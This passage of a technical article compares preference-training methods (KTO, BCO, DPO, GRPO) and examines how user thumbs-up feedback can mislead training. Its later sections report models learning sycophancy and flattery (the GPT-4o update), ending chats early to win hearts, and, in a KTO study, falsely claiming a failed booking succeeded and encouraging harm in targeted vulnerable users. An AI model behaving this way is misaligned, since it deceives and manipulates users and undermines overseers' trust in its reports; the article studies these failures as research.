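| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

KTO and BCO treat well-learned answers almost identically. But when the model has made a desirable answer far less likely, as in the top row, BCO gives it about 150 times as much weight as KTO does. KTO therefore wastes the label if it is right, but avoids training hard on a mistake, as BCO does, if it is wrong.

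Ethayarajh and colleagues had already tried KTO with BCO's curve. It did worse at mathematics and reasoning, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 12.5% to 7.4%. But that variant kept KTO's reference point, and Jung and colleagues object to the reference point as well as the curve.

### The dispute over clamping at zero

KTO's reference point cannot fall below zero, and Jung and colleagues argue that this limits the model. KTO pushes desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it, so the average implied reward of the training answers stays close to that point. But as the model learns, that average should become negative.

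For example, suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, and training changes this to 90% and 10%. The implied rewards are log 1.8, or 0.59, and log 0.2, or −1.61. Their average over the reference model's answers is −0.51, and any change to the probabilities makes this average negative. The training answers often resemble the reference model's output, especially after SFT on the same data, so a reference point held at zero would keep the trained model close to where it started. BCO's reference point can fall below zero.

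The same example can also be used to defend KTO, which defines its reference point as an average over the trained model's own answers. With the answers weighted 90 to 10, that average is +0.37, and an average of this kind can never be negative. The clamp is therefore correct for the quantity KTO is meant to estimate. Which baseline trains a better model is still disputed.

Jung and colleagues report that the clamp obstructed training in their experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues worry about the opposite error, that KTO's estimate could be too low if a model learns to avoid bad answers after any prompt. When they fixed the reference point at zero, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 49.5 and the BBH score from 52.6 to 49.0. A positive reference point evidently helped on both benchmarks, but they didn't try a negative one.

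### BCO against KTO and DPO

Jung and colleagues compared the three methods on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each run with three random seeds and using GPT-4o as the judge. On two sets of pairwise preferences, UltraFeedback and Capybara, KTO beat SFT but did worse than DPO in most cases. BCO generally performed about as well as DPO. It did better on the two larger models trained on UltraFeedback, but the difference was not statistically significant.

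A third test used HelpSteer2, in which each prompt has two answers with separate helpfulness scores. DPO trained on these pairs, treating the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one and leaving out ties. For BCO and KTO, an answer with the top score of 4 counted as a thumbs-up and any other answer as a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO on all four models, but KTO did so only on the two small ones.

Turning HelpSteer2's scores into pairs discards how good each answer is. If two answers score 2 and 1, DPO learns to favour the 2, while BCO learns that both are poor. That may partly explain why BCO won. It can't explain why KTO did worse than BCO, because both had the same labels.

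### Whether KTO had a fair learning rate

Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three methods, 5 × 10⁻⁷ on UltraFeedback and Capybara and 2 × 10⁻⁷ on HelpSteer2. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at a rate 10 to 25 times as high, because its implied rewards, measured from the reference point, tend to be much smaller than DPO's. These tests may therefore have left KTO undertrained. Hugging Face, however, advises staying at or below 1 × 10⁻⁶, which makes the shared rate look less unreasonable.

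But Ethayarajh and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method in their own paper's main experiments. They used DPO's default rate and set β to DPO's usual 0.1. These settings may have put KTO at a disadvantage, but it still matched or beat DPO. A shared learning rate therefore can't by itself explain why Jung and colleagues found that KTO performed worse. The two teams also used different models and judges, and their data only partly overlapped.

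DPO may have had its own disadvantage in the KTO paper. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a β of 0.1 worked best for DPO in most settings, but they took its learning rate and optimizer from the original DPO paper. Where they recommend settings at the higher learning rate, they give results only for KTO. So neither team compared KTO and DPO with each at its best learning rate.

Equal treatment of KTO and DPO is also hard to define. Splitting a preference pair produces two examples, so at the same batch size KTO makes twice as many updates as DPO per pass over the data. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues doubled KTO's batch size to keep the number of updates equal. The KTO paper used a batch size of 32 throughout, which may have given KTO extra updates. Extra updates can't explain KTO's whole lead, because most of it remained on UltraFeedback when KTO saw only one answer per prompt.

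### Comparisons that tuned each method

*SimPO* (Meng and colleagues, 2024) introduced another pairwise method and tuned the hyperparameters of each competing method. On Arena-Hard, DPO beat KTO by 10.4% to 5.6% in one experiment and lost by 16.3% to 17.9% in another.

Meng and colleagues released their trained models, and Mao and colleagues retested them on a wider range of tasks. Each model had learned from pairs of its own answers, the best and worst of five as scored by a reward model.

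| Test | Llama-3-8B before | DPO | KTO | Mistral-7B before | DPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 36.1 | 62.2 | 45.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 | 27.7 |
| Wild-Bench (score on real user requests) | 29.2 | 39.5 | 34.7 | 25.6 | 29.7 | 30.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.5 | 70.5 | 78.8 | 42.7 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 6.8 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
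| CRUX (reasoning about code) | 38.1 | 31.8 | 38.9 | 25.1 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.4 | 56.4 | 63.7 | 53.0 | 53.2 | 52.8 |

On Llama-3, DPO gained 26 points on Arena-Hard and KTO gained fewer than 10. DPO still led by 60.4% to 45.4% after a correction for length, so longer answers don't explain the gap. But DPO also lowered the model's scores by 8 points in school mathematics and by about 6 each in code reasoning and general knowledge, while KTO did not lower them. On Mistral, the two methods were close throughout.

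The Llama-3 results are consistent with the underfitting that Ethayarajh and colleagues warn about. A method that changes the model less will usually gain less from the preference data and do less damage to the model's other abilities. The results also make it hard to blame KTO's weaker performance on poor tuning alone. DPO would have been the better choice here for a chatbot, and KTO for a model that also has to do mathematics or read code.

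Smaller models show less of a difference. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) gives average scores across eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and writing. DPO and KTO tied at 4.70 on SmolLM-3B. DPO scored 6.45 to KTO's 6.31 on Llama-3.2-3B, and 7.39 to 7.28 on Qwen3-4B. KTO scored slightly below the original model in all three cases, and DPO never improved on it by more than 0.12, so neither method had much effect.

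Mao and colleagues' own method, BNF, helps separate the two objections to KTO. It learns from single labelled answers, and on the same Llama-3 data it scored 52.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 45.8% for KTO and 62.2% for DPO. Changing the loss therefore closed nearly two-fifths of the gap between KTO and DPO without comparing any answers. The remaining ten points could reflect information that only comparisons provide, or a loss for single labels that could still be improved.

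## The case that the source of feedback matters more than its format

After choosing between DPO and KTO, a developer still has to decide which model writes the answers and who judges them. In several experiments, these decisions mattered more than whether the judgments came as pairs or single labels.

### Fresh answers against stored ones

Most tests of KTO against DPO used offline training, in which a model learns from a fixed set of answers. In online training, the model keeps writing new answers as it changes and learns from judgments of them. In *Humanline*, Liu and colleagues tested DPO, KTO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement-learning method often used for reasoning models, both offline and online.

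They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the offline runs, an untouched copy of that model wrote all the answers in advance. For the online runs, the model in training wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts, learned from them, and moved on to the next 1,024. In both cases a reward model scored the answers and the team formed pairs from the scores, which they split into single labels for KTO. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

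| Method | Offline | Offline, with the humanline changes | Online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

Online training raised the win rates by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6. DPO and KTO were less than a point apart when trained offline, while moving to online training raised KTO's win rate by five points and DPO's by seven. Online DPO led online KTO by 2.5 points, but that gap could be due to chance because comparable runs had standard errors of about 1.4.

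Comparisons still helped to produce KTO's labels. Liu and colleagues found that KTO worked better online when they paired answers and split each pair into one good and one bad example than when they labeled answers good above one score and bad below another. This is probably because split pairs keep the labels balanced across easy and hard prompts.

The "humanline" changes in the middle column are meant to get the benefit of online training from stored answers. The first updates the reference model, which DPO and KTO normally keep frozen. At regular intervals, it takes the trained model's weights from one step earlier, so the implied reward measures recent change instead of all change since training began. The second clips each token's probability ratio between the two models. In these experiments the limits were 0.22 and 4.48, and a token whose ratio fell outside them stopped influencing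 the update. Updating the reference model brought most of the improvement, but closing the gap took both changes. Offline GRPO with the changes ran more than six times as fast as online GRPO.

With the changes, offline KTO matches online KTO only when win rates are corrected for length. Without that correction, the changes raised offline KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, while online KTO reached 19.5%.

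Liu and colleagues derive both changes, fresh answers and clipping, from the part of prospect theory that KTO left out, which concerns how people distort probabilities. They argue that fresh answers are closer than stored ones to what people think the model might produce, and that clipping imitates the distortion. But they assume, without measuring it, that people misjudge the probabilities of text as they do those of monetary outcomes, so the changes may work for some other reason.

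Even with the humanline changes, not every set of stored answers matches online training. When the team trained Gemma-2-27B with DPO, answers written by Llama-3-8B gave a win rate of 48.6%, and answers to the same prompts by Gemma-2-9B gave 56.6%. The humanline changes raised these to 56.3% and 67.5%, compared with 66.5% for online training. As a rough check, the team suggests measuring the probability that the starting model assigns to the stored answers, because training on the least likely quarter gave clearly worse results. This matters for a company with years of stored thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, since an older or quite different model may have written the answers.

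Developers can also settle for answers that are only slightly out of date. According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh says that developers of the Chinese coding model GLM-5 combined online and humanline training by using answers from a slightly older version of the model.

### Right-or-wrong marks

In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and developers commonly train reasoning models with correctness as the only reward. Such a reward is a binary label on a single answer, like a thumbs-up, so nobody has to say which of two solutions is better. Liu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct mainly on correctness, with a little credit for formatting, and it solved 59.3% of the problems in the MATH500 test. With the humanline changes, it did equally well when they collected new answers 1/64 as often. The wide use of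 this kind of training strongly supports the view that binary labels are enough, provided they are accurate.

However, GRPO doesn't use the labels one at a time. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which determines how strongly training pushes that answer up or down:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

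Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and one answer in a group of four is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The same labels count differently when the model finds the problem easier or harder:

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
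| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none are correct | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none are wrong |

When GRPO samples four answers to a problem, a correct answer counts three times as much if it is the only correct one as it does if three are correct. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the labels have no effect. GRPO therefore turns binary labels back into a comparison, and it gives each prompt its own baseline, which KTO does only in theory. In a group of two answers with different rewards, the advantages are always 1 and −1, which amounts to a pairwise preference.

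Sampling a group of answers to each prompt is practical when a program grades them, but a chatbot user normally sees and rates only one. A developer can instead train a reward model on the thumbs and use it to score several new answers to each prompt. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested how much accuracy a reward model loses by learning from unpaired labels. From each pair in a public preference dataset, they discarded one answer at random and labelled the other good or bad. The reward model trained on these labels was 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on whole pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. These labels, too, began as comparisons, so the test doesn't measure how good real thumbs are.

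### Who clicks

Han and colleagues work at Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on an answer. Users do so for about 0.1% of messages. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) says that thumbs and similar ratings usually cover less than a few percent of interactions. The people who leave them tend to be delighted or, far more often, annoyed.

Differences in who responds can badly distort feedback. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 answers are good, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The developer receives 80 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs, an approval rate of 29% even though 80% of the answers were good. The counts would be the same if only half the answers were good and the response rates were 1.6% and 4%, so the developer can't distinguish the two cases from the clicks alone.

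Morandi and Viswanathan simulated optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on answers whose quality they already knew. The raw approval rate missed the true figure by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction came within 4 to 13 points when they supplied rough figures for how often thumbs-ups arrive and how far thumbs-downs outnumber them. Without those figures, similar corrections missed by 22 to 33 points. Even a good correction of this kind estimates only average quality, so a developer can't use it to choose which labels to train on, and KTO's weights can't recover the opinions of people who never click.

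Sincere approval can also be a poor guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They used an automated classifier to find chats that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or scripting messages to a partner word for word. Chats with a moderate or severe risk of this had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, which a thumbs-up given at the time can't reflect. However, severe cases were rare, with the most common kind appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in ordinary traffic, and the people who rate chats may not be typical users.

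### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem on a large scale. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It also says that this feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down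 usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards and doesn't mention KTO, so the episode provides evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback but little about KTO's loss function.

Asking the same users to compare two answers probably would not have prevented the problem. Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on a small share of users and looks at their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those tests looked good for this update, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI hasn't published the side-by-side results separately, so they may have been less favourable than the thumbs ratings.

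Comparisons might still reward flattery. Suppose the reward a user perceives is the quality of an answer plus a bonus for flattery. A comparison cancels only what the two answers have in common, so any difference in flattery remains. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two answers are equally good and flattery adds 1 to the reward of one of them, users choose that answer 73% of the time. Sharma and colleagues found a related weakness in a model trained to predict human preferences. Although its training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher.

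OpenAI's remedies did not change the format of the feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

### Training for hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues tested the effect of users' reactions on a model in a more controlled way. They trained a reward model on a million messages, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict which answers users would give a heart. They then used it in reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, together with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety based on expert annotators' pairwise preferences. The method was not KTO, and an answer without a heart counted as a negative example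 even though the user may have liked it.

The team gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tried each version on at least a million live prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

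People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to end conversations early, and with the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so predicting hearts better wouldn't have fixed the problem. Han and colleagues instead kept the weight on the reward model's scores low. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

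New users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active a week or two later, but this correlation doesn't show that training a model to get more hearts makes users stay.

### KTO with users who can be misled

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, collected the users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and trained the model on the rated conversations. Other language models played the users, who asked for things like emotional support or help booking a trip.

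Within a few rounds the model learned to behave harmfully to win approval. In the booking task, its attempt to buy a ticket failed, but the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the failure, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear that. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model identified them from details of their background and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

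The team tried two kinds of remedy:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy task, yet it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.
- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of the trip instead.

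Williams and colleagues chose the users' weaknesses themselves, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback but not how common such feedback is. They blame the feedback rather than KTO, and preliminary runs with a different training method gave similar results. The booking task supports their view, because a user who can't see the error would probably prefer the false confirmation in a side-by-side comparison too, whereas a judge with access to the booking record could spot the lie and mark it with a single thumbs-down. Another advantage of paid annotators is that the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it, so it can't tailor its deception to them.

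### What users know that other judges miss

Replacing users with outside judges also has a drawback, because users know what they wanted. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 real cases in which a user had objected to an answer. They asked models to revise the answer with and without seeing the objection. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the objection and 70% when it didn't. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26% of cases, respectively.

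They then had a stronger AI judge compare the two revisions in the cases where only the one based on the objection had solved the problem. The judge, which could also declare a tie, chose the successful revision only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. A developer who used this judge to produce pairwise preferences would often have trained the model towards the worse answer.

The figures for real conversations are uncertain, because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had solved the problem. Agreement was much better on a second set of answers, in which the researchers had planted errors. The judge chose the corrected answer in that set 55% of the time for Gemini and 81% for Qwen. The real users' objections were also written in words, so the model could use them to work out what to fix, while a thumbs-down would have indicated only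 that something was wrong.
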